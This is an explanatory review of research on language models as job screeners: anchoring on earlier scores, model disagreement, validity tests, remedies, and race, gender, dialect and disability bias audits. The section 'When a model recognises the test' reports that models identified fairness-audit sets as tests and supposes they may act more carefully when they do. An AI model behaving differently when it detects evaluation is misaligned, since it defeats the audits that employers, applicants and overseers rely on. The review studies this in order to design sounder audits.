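A person's file often contains an earlier verdict, such as a recruiter's rating from a previous application. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a verdict influences the next one. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, the researchers described the text as a revision and added a supposed earlier score. Because they had drawn this score at random from below the pass mark, it carried no information about the text.

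Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a low score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of its scores that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. Two of the Llama models hardly changed. A closer look at a few cases suggested, most clearly for GPT-4.1, that the presence of a low score mattered more than whether it was 1 or 3. In a separate test on human-labelled company data, showing the model a wrong earlier label made it abandon about 10 per cent of its correct answers.

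These were judgments of texts, so the effect on judgments of people could be larger or smaller. Other kinds of review show similar results. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimates that the first reviewer's recommendation on a scientific paper had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's final verdicts, compared with 0.193 in those of human committees. A model's own earlier answers can also influence it. In *AMEL* (2026), where models reviewed computer code, a series of negative verdicts influenced the next verdict in the same conversation more than a series of positive ones did. This is a good reason to start a new conversation for each applicant.

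An earlier opinion is sometimes relevant. If a careful recruiter interviewed Lund last year and rated her 2 out of 5, the insurer may want to take that into account. But if the model lowers its score because it was shown the 2, and the recruiter then treats the model's score as a second opinion, the same interview has counted against her twice.

### The choice of model

Models can disagree even when given the same file, prompt and answer format. In *AutoScreen-FW* (Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima, 2026), GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3 each rated 1,655 Japanese résumés as high or low quality. These résumés consist largely of answers to open questions, such as why the applicant wants the job, because many Japanese employers hire graduates more for their potential than for their experience.

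The three models disagreed on 39 per cent of the résumés. There were only two possible verdicts, so every disagreement was two against one, which means that two of the three pairs of models differed. An employer that switched from one of these models to another would therefore change the verdict on 26 per cent of résumés on average (39 × 2/3). GPT-5.1 gave favourable verdicts most often. Some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation, and there were no recruiters' verdicts for comparison, so it is unclear which model was closest to human judgment.

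The same gap in a résumé also affects scores more with some models than with others. Roy and colleagues found that removing only the evidence of SQL from the backend engineer's résumé lowered the estimated score by 19.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 3.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing the evidence of automated testing slightly raised the estimate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more consistent, but an employer would have to test that on its own files.

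### What the remedies fix

Averaging several runs is the simplest remedy. Suppose Lund's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the runs are independent, the average of nine has a standard deviation of only 2 (6 ÷ √9). But if a damaged layout lowers her score by 5 points every time, it will lower the average by 5 points too. Averaging also wouldn't change the result for the backend engineer, whom MiniMax-M3 shortlisted on all 20 runs. Repeated runs may be more useful for flagging unreliable results. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each file twice and sending the ones with unstable results to a person, which would catch roughly three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a change of name.

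Rotating the order works well for pairs. The employer asks twice, with the candidates swapped, and accepts the result only if the same person wins both times. With a model as sensitive to order as Nemotron-3-Ultra, many pairs will probably remain undecided. Larger groups need many more runs, since four candidates have 24 possible orders and five have 120. Scoring each candidate separately avoids the effect of candidate order, but Chen and Xiao scored candidates this way and still found high flip rates.

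Scoring the evidence item by item makes mistakes easier to find. If a checklist marks SQL as present, a recruiter can look for it in the résumé, but they can't check an overall score of 74 that way. The checklist can still be wrong, though. In tests by Roy and colleagues, all four models reliably detected added qualifications but varied widely in detecting missing ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87 per cent of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26 per cent. An employer that applied a fixed rule to such a checklist would get repeatable results based on wrong entries, and would still have to decide how much each item should count.

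Warnings in the prompt have mixed results. Telling models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé reduced self-preference from 79 to 30 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 per cent in GPT-4o. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that score's effect on the scores they tested, although the warning helped somewhat with the company data. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is safer. Employers can't do the same with a reference, which is also someone's opinion, because they want the model to consider it.

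To reduce the effect of framing, Lim and colleagues propose having the model answer, restate the question the opposite way, write itself guidelines for answering consistently and then revise its first answer. This takes four requests instead of one. On a standard test of social stereotypes, it reduced the difference between framings by 92 per cent on average, and it also helped with the decisions about people. A simpler check is to ask both questions and have a recruiter read the file if the model would both accept and reject the applicant.

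Using several models can reduce the influence of any one of them, but the quality of their combined verdict depends on how well each one judges. Xu, Li and Jiang added two very small models to each judge and took the majority verdict, which reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82 to 30 per cent. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have reduced it to 41 per cent, because the coins would match half the time and decide the verdict at random. Lower self-preference is therefore weak evidence that the panel judges applicants better.

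For cutoffs, Roy and colleagues recommend that employers run a small pilot for each type of job before they rely on a score. In the insurer's pilot, experienced recruiters would judge a sample of past applications without seeing the scores. The insurer would then choose the cutoff that best separates the people the recruiters would interview from the rest. That cutoff would hold only for the model, prompt and job tested, so the insurer would have to repeat the pilot whenever it changed one of them. The cutoff would also reflect any mistakes the recruiters made.

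## Whether model scores track real competence

Researchers who call a model's scores accurate may mean that the scores agree with human raters, that they rank a candidate above one the researchers deliberately made weaker, or that they predict how people later perform. Employers mostly care about later performance, which is the hardest to test. For example, if an insurer hiring analysts sets its score cutoff to match its recruiters' decisions, it learns whether the model agrees with the recruiters, but not whether either can pick good analysts.

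Suppose the insurer's recruiters and its model each divide 100 applicants for analyst jobs into a better half and a worse half. Both rate people higher if they talk fluently about their work, so they agree on 96 of the 100. As an experiment, the insurer hires everyone. A year later, 30 of the 50 people the model put in the better half are good analysts, and so are 30 of the 50 it put in the worse half. The model's ratings are therefore useless for choosing analysts, even though they closely match the recruiters'.

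### Agreement with human raters

Models can agree closely with people when the task is narrow and the scoring guide is detailed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) had six models score aspiring school principals' written answers about hiring teachers. With detailed prompts, the better models agreed strongly with trained human scorers. But *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 résumés from real job openings with human ratings and found only a slight correlation, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

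Scores from automated video interviews can agree with other measures of a competency much more closely than they predict job performance. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* tested models built for these interviews, not general language models. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with other measures of the same competencies, but only 0.24 with job performance in five organisations. A correlation of 0.24 is useful to an employer with many applicants, but it leaves most of the differences in performance unexplained.

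### Candidates with a known order

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested screeners without outcome data by inventing candidates whose correct ranking they knew. They collected 186 job descriptions from the hiring platform Greenhouse and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. For each job, a model wrote a résumé that met all the requirements and no more. It then removed one to three requirements to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. Roy and colleagues built their résumés in much the same way.

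The correct order follows from a simple rule. If Lund has every relevant qualification that Daniel Roth has and at least one more, she is the better candidate. To make equal pairs, the researchers reworded a copy of a résumé without changing its qualifications, then gave the two versions different signals of race and gender, such as names or awards. The correct answer for these pairs is to choose neither candidate. The two main measures are:

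score on unequal pairs = pairs in which the model picks the stronger candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

score on equal pairs = pairs in which the model declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs.

Castleman and colleagues call the first measure "criterion validity", though it doesn't involve later performance. The table gives their results in percentages. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the second is for résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns cover software engineering only.

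| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Unequal pairs, real résumés | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87, 93 | 99, 99 | 92 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 83, 90 | 98, 99 | 87 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82, 88 | 98, 98 | 90 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73, 84 | 95, 99 | 90 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74, 82 | 96, 99 | 81 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66, 73 | 91, 95 | 83 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64, 67 | 73, 81 | 66 | 18 |
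| GPT-4o mini | 50, 59 | 86, 97 | 70 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44, 50 | 76, 88 | 43 | 96 |

Refusals to choose made up 94 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's errors on unequal pairs, which is why it seems worse than a coin toss when candidates are one qualification apart and why its score on equal pairs is excellent. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose someone, and in about two-thirds of its errors it chose the weaker candidate. For the median model, 93 per cent of errors were refusals. Castleman and colleagues warn that such errors could deny thousands of qualified people a job. A system that treats "can't decide" as a rejection could do that, but one that sends those pairs to a recruiter would mainly take up the recruiter's time.

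Scores on unequal pairs fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. Castleman and colleagues report that the wording of the prompt mattered less, with a standard deviation of about 4 per cent across three versions. Chen and Xiao's validity scores also measure how well models recover a built-in order. All these models are at least a year old. Larger and newer ones did better in this test, so current models would probably score higher.

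Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can do the hardest part of hiring, which is choosing between applicants with different strengths. Real applicants rarely have everything a rival has and more. If Lund has more experience and Roth has better SQL, the rule doesn't determine who should win, so the test leaves such pairs out. It mostly checks whether a model notices a missing qualification. A screener needs this ability, but Castleman and colleagues describe success on their measures as "necessary but not sufficient".

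### The AI interview experiment

The largest experiment with real outcomes, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), tested an AI interviewer at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomised the 67,056 eligible applicants into three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's results on a test of language and analytical skills.

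Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 per cent got job offers, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a human. They were also more likely to start the job (6.62 against 5.63 per cent) and to be working there a month later (5.42 against 4.62 per cent). The relative increases are 12, 18 and 17 per cent. Jabarian and Henkel add in the 2026 version of their paper that the workers hired were no less productive.

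The experiment shows that a model can collect evidence that people then use well. Because people judged the applicants, it does not test whether a model can tell good workers from bad ones. The AI interviews covered a median of nine topics and the human interviews five, partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early.

The extra offers may also have come partly from separating interviewing from judging. Recruiters judged their own interviews in the human group, but in the AI group they judged interviews they had not conducted. A group in which one recruiter judged another's interviews would have helped to settle this.

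The results may not carry over to Lund's kind of job. A month is a short time, and people can stay in a call centre job without being good at it. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's caution that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. The paper discloses that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study.

In the field experiments in *Better Together* (2025), an AI interviewed candidates and gave recruiters written reports on the interviews. That brings the model closer to judging, but the outcome measured was again the human review, not performance at work. There is little direct evidence on whether a general language model's own scores predict performance. A dissertation from Auburn University, *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, found that competency scores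 from language models improved predictions of outcomes more than scores from older models did. The university has embargoed the full text for five years, so other researchers can't yet check the analysis.

### The people nobody hired

Tests of prediction are rare partly because employers, like lenders, can't see how the people they turn away would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome used to check a prediction. Jabarian and Henkel could match only 4,160 applications to employee data, about 6 per cent of the total. Random assignment let them compare the two kinds of interview fairly, but it couldn't show how many rejected applicants would have done well.

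A useful score can look weak when an employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants who score 40 would make good analysts, compared with 60 per cent of those who score 70 and 65 per cent of those who score 90. If an insurer hires only applicants who score 70 or more, its records will show the success rate rising by just 5 percentage points between scores of 70 and 90. The records will miss the rise of 40 percentage points between scores of 40 and 70, because the insurer hired nobody who scored below 70. Psychologists call this range restriction.

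A cutoff can also hide bad scores. If the model scores everyone with a career gap below the cutoff of 70, the insurer will never hire the people who would prove it wrong. Letting recruiters make exceptions doesn't fully solve this. A recruiter who hires Lund despite a score of 55 probably saw something impressive in her interview, so her success is weak evidence about other people who score 55. The insurer would learn more by hiring a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cutoff, but it would have to accept that some will fail.

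### Formulas against overall impressions

Much older research does include data on outcomes, at least for people who were selected. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that formulas predict behaviour at least as well as experts do. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a review of studies of health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average than experts' predictions.

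*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students to compare predictions made by experts with predictions made by a formula. In nearly all the samples, the experts had at least as much information as the formula. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what happened later.

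| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Experts lose accuracy by giving facts the wrong weights and by changing the weights from one person to the next. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research that found a formula imitating an expert's past judgments usually predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's own weights every time.

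Kuncel and colleagues argue that experts' insights add little or no accuracy on average, though defenders of holistic judgment say an expert can notice when an unusual fact matters for one applicant and can adapt when a job changes. Kuncel and colleagues also found no evidence of jobs changing so much that a formula stopped working. A formula doesn't need a lot of past data either, since experts can set the weights themselves.

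Holistic review and the formula nearly tied on academic outcomes other than grades. This is the best support for holistic review in the data, although the holistic figure comes from only 161 students. A university may also want things that no study has measured as an outcome, such as a class whose members learn from one another. For job performance, the formula's advantage is large enough that an employer would need a good reason to ignore it.

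A language model that fills in a checklist counts as using a formula only if a program adds up its marks with fixed weights. If the model gives its own overall score, the judgment is still holistic. The studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled all tested human judges, so a model's holistic scores may not lose as much accuracy as people's do. A model may apply its weights more consistently than a person, as Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to do with freelancers.

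A formula also can't correct poor ratings. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine frontier models on answers to interview questions. Their ratings on a five-point scale varied about as much as ratings on a two-category scale would, and repeated ratings of the same answers were unreliable. If Lund's 4 for SQL and 5 for experience both mean "good", their sum gives the insurer less information than it seems to.

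### Integrity and other traits

A rating of someone's character is harder to check than a rating of their skill. Running a query shows whether it works, but most studies of character compare the model's rating with a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The models' ratings were stable across repeated runs, but none had a correlation above 0.27 with people's own answers. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) reported correlations below 0.26, even for models given extra training for the task.

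*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) found more favourable results using people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by someone who knows them usually do, or better. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the ratings also predicted stress and social behaviour. But people keeping a diary for researchers have little reason to make themselves look good, unlike Lund, who wrote her cover letter to get a job.

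Evidence from job interviews is mixed. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes InterviewBERT, a specialised model that predicted six personality traits from more than 3 million interview transcripts, with an average correlation of 0.37. One of the traits was honesty-humility, the closest of the six to integrity, but the average doesn't show how well the model predicted that trait.

In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had behaved at work. The automated scores agreed moderately with human ratings and helped predict how often people said they did helpful things beyond their duties. But the scores did not distinguish well between traits. An employer could read a high conscientiousness score as evidence of that trait when it partly reflects a good general impression.

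None of these studies compares integrity ratings with people's later behavior. Self-reports are a particularly poor substitute, because a dishonest applicant can describe himself as honest, and a model that rates him as honest will then match his questionnaire. A better test would have a model rate new employees' integrity from their applications, hide the ratings from their managers, and compare those ratings years later with records of misconduct such as false expense claims. Serious misconduct is rare, so the test would need many employees, and it would still exclude applicants the employer had rejected.

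## Whether equally qualified people are treated differently by group

Audits disagree about which applicants language models favour when qualifications are equal. Some found that models penalise Black applicants or men, others found that they favour women and minorities, and several recent ones found little difference. The results differ partly because the models have changed. But the audits also differ in how they signal a person's group, what they ask the model to decide and which comparisons they make, and these choices can reverse a result.

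### The first audits

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. The researchers added 120 names to 554 public résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better than Black-associated names in 85.1 per cent of the tests, while women's names did significantly better than men's in only 11.1 per cent. Résumés with Black men's names did worst. The result depended partly on how the researchers chose the names, because how common a name is in written text also affects its ranking. Matching names by frequency in a different way could change whether Black or White names did better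 in most of the tests.

In a trial with Texas teaching applications the same year, Gaebler and colleagues found moderate gaps in the opposite direction, favouring women and minorities.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names, experience, education and skills assigned at random. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, gives the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Such small gaps matter when many people score near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35 per cent of applicants pass, they would raise a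 Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

An audit of race alone would have missed most of these differences. If the groups are the same size, Black applicants score on average only 0.07 points lower than White applicants, because Black women's higher scores almost cancel out Black men's lower scores.

### A change of direction in newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, they used four pairs of candidates with Black and White names, or 24,024 pairs in all. They also tested 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs of men and women. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a positive gap means that White candidates or men got a yes more often. The middle columns count the pairs in which only one candidate got a yes, and † marks a gap that could easily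 be due to chance.

| Model | Race gap | Yes to White candidate only | Yes to Black candidate only | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35† | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16† | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
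| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03† |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.16† | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14† | 871 | 904 | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, is the only model that clearly favoured White candidates or men. The later models either favoured Black candidates and women or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training first moved models from the pro-White patterns in their source text to favouring minorities, and later towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. The only evidence on older models comes from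 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The test follows the design of a study of human employers, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), which sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. It found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was about the same, at 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that it was larger than the human gap, but they compare it with a figure of 1.6 points that they cite from the same study. The two gaps still mean different things, because the employers contacted 24 per cent of applicants, while GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to 91 per cent, rejecting about 10 per cent of Black candidates and 8 per cent of White ones.

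Human employers varied widely around the average. Kline and colleagues found no clear overall gap between men and women, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination. An employer likewise can't learn much about the model it uses from an average across models.

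### One model, opposite results

Release year doesn't fully explain these differences, because the same model can favour different groups in different tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked for scores, but men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. GPT-4o mini answered yes for women more often than for men, but when it acted as a recruiter in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), its salary estimates were on average $899 higher for men.

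Keita and colleagues had five models, most of them now old, assess a man's and a woman's version of each of 2,484 public résumés. The two versions had the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the men's versions higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the versions also differed in style. A woman might be described as "understanding" and a "people manager", and a man as "technical" and a "technical lead". When the researchers used the same descriptions for both, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert.

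Real files can describe equally qualified people differently depending on their group. Teresa Lund's reference calls her punctual and a pleasure to work with, but the same manager might have praised a man's technical skill instead. An audit that swaps only the names leaves the reference unchanged, so it can't detect the effect of that difference.

The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small open models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose gender or race the prompt stated. Ratings for women fell when advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and ratings for non-White candidates fell when advertisements asked for "seamless cultural fit". The gender result is harder to interpret because, in the main test, the advertisements being compared also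 had different job titles, such as Regional Director and Patient Care Coordinator.

Researchers can also mistake the effect of having any name for an effect of race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless copy. A Gemini model scored one weak résumé lower when it had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. If the researchers had tested only Black names, the lower score would have looked like racial bias.

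### Small average gaps and large individual differences

A model can treat two groups almost equally on average and still give different answers to many pairs of equally qualified people. The counts in the table can show both:

average gap = (pairs with a yes to the White candidate only − pairs with a yes to the Black candidate only) ÷ all pairs

share of split decisions = (pairs with a yes to the White candidate only + pairs with a yes to the Black candidate only) ÷ all pairs.

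GPT-OSS-120B favoured the White candidate in 1,382 pairs and the Black candidate in 1,421, a difference of 39 pairs, or 0.16 per cent of the total. But it gave two people with the same qualifications different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7 per cent.

The names may not have caused all of these splits. Gao and colleagues do not report how often a model changed its answer when they repeated a request. GPT-OSS-120B also answered yes for 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test. That difference is far larger than any gap between groups, and Gao and colleagues do not explain it.

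Differences between group averages can shrink while individual decisions become less reliable, so comparing only the averages can make the less reliable method look better. Nghiem and colleagues also had two models score each applicant in their résumé-summary experiment under eight names. When the models scored the full résumé, some racial groups consistently did better than others. When the models received only the sentence of the summary that assessed the applicant, those average differences almost disappeared, but changing the name changed more decisions. At a cutoff of 6 out of 10, the share of name pairs with different outcomes rose from 5.6 to 8.8 per cent with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and from 2.9 to 10.2 per cent with Gemma.

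### An audit of hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains the conflicting results. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3), asking for ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates, with ties allowed.

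They planned 36 comparisons. For each of the three fields in each of the three answer formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. About two comparisons would look significant by chance even if the models treated all groups equally, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none met. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which may be a small real preference or chance. Gao and colleagues found a gap of about one percentage point in Qwen3.5-397B, which both audits tested, but they used different candidates and a different prompt.

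The order in which candidates were listed affected their rank about as much as their names did. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. On a common scale, this effect is nearly twice the largest group difference, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more than names.

A mistake in the audit created one apparent bias. In the part of the experiment with a reworded question, the Black names were on weaker applications, so Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than they should. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

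### When a model recognises the test

Some of the rankings contained one application under four names, as in a traditional correspondence audit. The models ranked all four equally every time. When shown these requests again and asked what they were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in normal use, so these ties are weak evidence of fairness.

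The models may have had reasons other than recognising a fairness test for ranking the applications equally. They also gave equal ranks whenever the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described those sets as fairness tests just as often. Equal ranks are also the correct answer for equally qualified candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from disguised sets. Each set contained four applications of differing quality, and across the sets each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. When the models described the purpose of the sets in their own words, they identified only 2 per cent as fairness tests. That figure rose to 70 per cent when the researchers offered a list of possible purposes. But the models also chose "fairness test" for 74 per cent of sets with no racial difference, so the list probably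 suggested the answer.

### What a null result can rule out

An audit may find no difference because there is none, or because the test is too weak to detect one. An equivalence test helps distinguish these cases. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference of that size. For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.067 positions as that threshold, the largest penalty in the charity study.

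The first 150 disguised sets of hiring applications were too few to rule out a meaningful difference by race. The plausible effect of a Black name ranged from a loss of 0.15 positions to a gain of 0.20. The researchers then added 600 sets, which brought the estimate to a gain of 0.008 positions and ruled out a difference of more than 0.052 in either direction. Even a penalty of 0.052 would move a candidate down only one place in about 19 rankings. Because 0.052 is below the threshold of 0.067, the results firmly rule out a meaningful difference in hiring, at least between Black and White names under these prompts. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had planned the extra sets before seeing the first result.

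The audit added no sets in lending or triage. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field.

To test an audit with a planted control, researchers add a disparity of known size to the data and check whether their analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings. When they planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 positions, their analysis gave estimates of 0.48 and 0.19. When they planted 0.10 and 0.05, it gave 0.08 and 0.03, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. The controls show that the audit would catch a large bias, but they don't show that it would catch one as small as the penalty in dispute.

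### Background without a name

Some public employers remove names, gender and nationality from applications to prevent discrimination, though the Texas applications still revealed race and gender without such details. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether language models can infer an applicant's ethnic background from ordinary prose. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, each listing English as the only language, and varied only a section on community work, activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The clues ranged from explicit to subtle. They then asked nine open models to name the background or answer that it couldn't be determined.

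The models identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time overall, and every time when the clues were explicit. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 per cent across models. Software can easily delete a name or a language entry, but an employer could remove these clues only by deleting the whole section they appear in, including any experience relevant to the job.

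A model that can identify someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao asked models for suitability scores out of 100, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points. When they asked for a yes-or-no decision, most models shortlisted everyone, which left no differences to measure. All the résumés met every mandatory requirement, so the test could easily miss a bias that affects only borderline applicants.

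Chen and Xiao found that apparent discrimination against non-Anglo résumés disappeared when the models were allowed to declare a tie, which seven of the nine did in at least 94 per cent of pairs. When the models had to choose, they selected non-Anglo résumés at only 39 per cent of the rate for the Anglo résumés they were compared with, but they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first.

### Dialect, disability and age

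Tests that only change names can't show how a model reacts to the way people write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that models associated African American English with much more negative traits than those they gave when asked directly about African Americans, and that the dialect affected their decisions about people.

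This problem persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard English, and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The hireability gap was statistically significant in 14 of the models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that telling models which dialect a text was in often made the bias worse. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), all ten models associated the dialect with negative traits when the writer was a possible roommate, so the bias could also affect housing decisions.

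A lower rating for tone may be fair in some jobs, because an employer may have a reason to want standard English in reports for clients. But 16 of the 19 models also rated the writers as less intelligent, and dialect is not evidence of intelligence. The risk of unfair ratings is probably greater for interview transcripts, essays and social media posts than for résumés, which most people write in standard English. Eighteen of the 19 also rated the dialect as more toxic, which could lead a moderation system to penalize harmless posts.

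In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested the disability question on many application forms. Models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over equally qualified candidates who declined to answer. Employers often collect these answers to monitor diversity, and they can avoid this particular bias by keeping the answers out of the prompt.

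There is less evidence on age. Kline and colleagues found that employers replied 0.6 percentage points less often to applicants whose graduation dates implied they were over 40. Gao and colleagues matched their candidates on age, so their test can't show whether models do the same. The models that lent more to 60-year-olds in Lerman and Dover's experiment might not favour them as job applicants.

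The evidence on caste in India is mixed. Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference in their own name test. They cite one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another in which caste-associated names had no significant effect.

### Prompts and internal edits against bias

Instructions to avoid bias have worked well in some simple tests, including the 2024 mortgage experiments. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that these instructions become unreliable when the prompt contains details an employer might include. With a short prompt and an instruction against bias, the models treated Black and White candidates similarly. When the researchers added a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates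 for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than equally qualified White ones.

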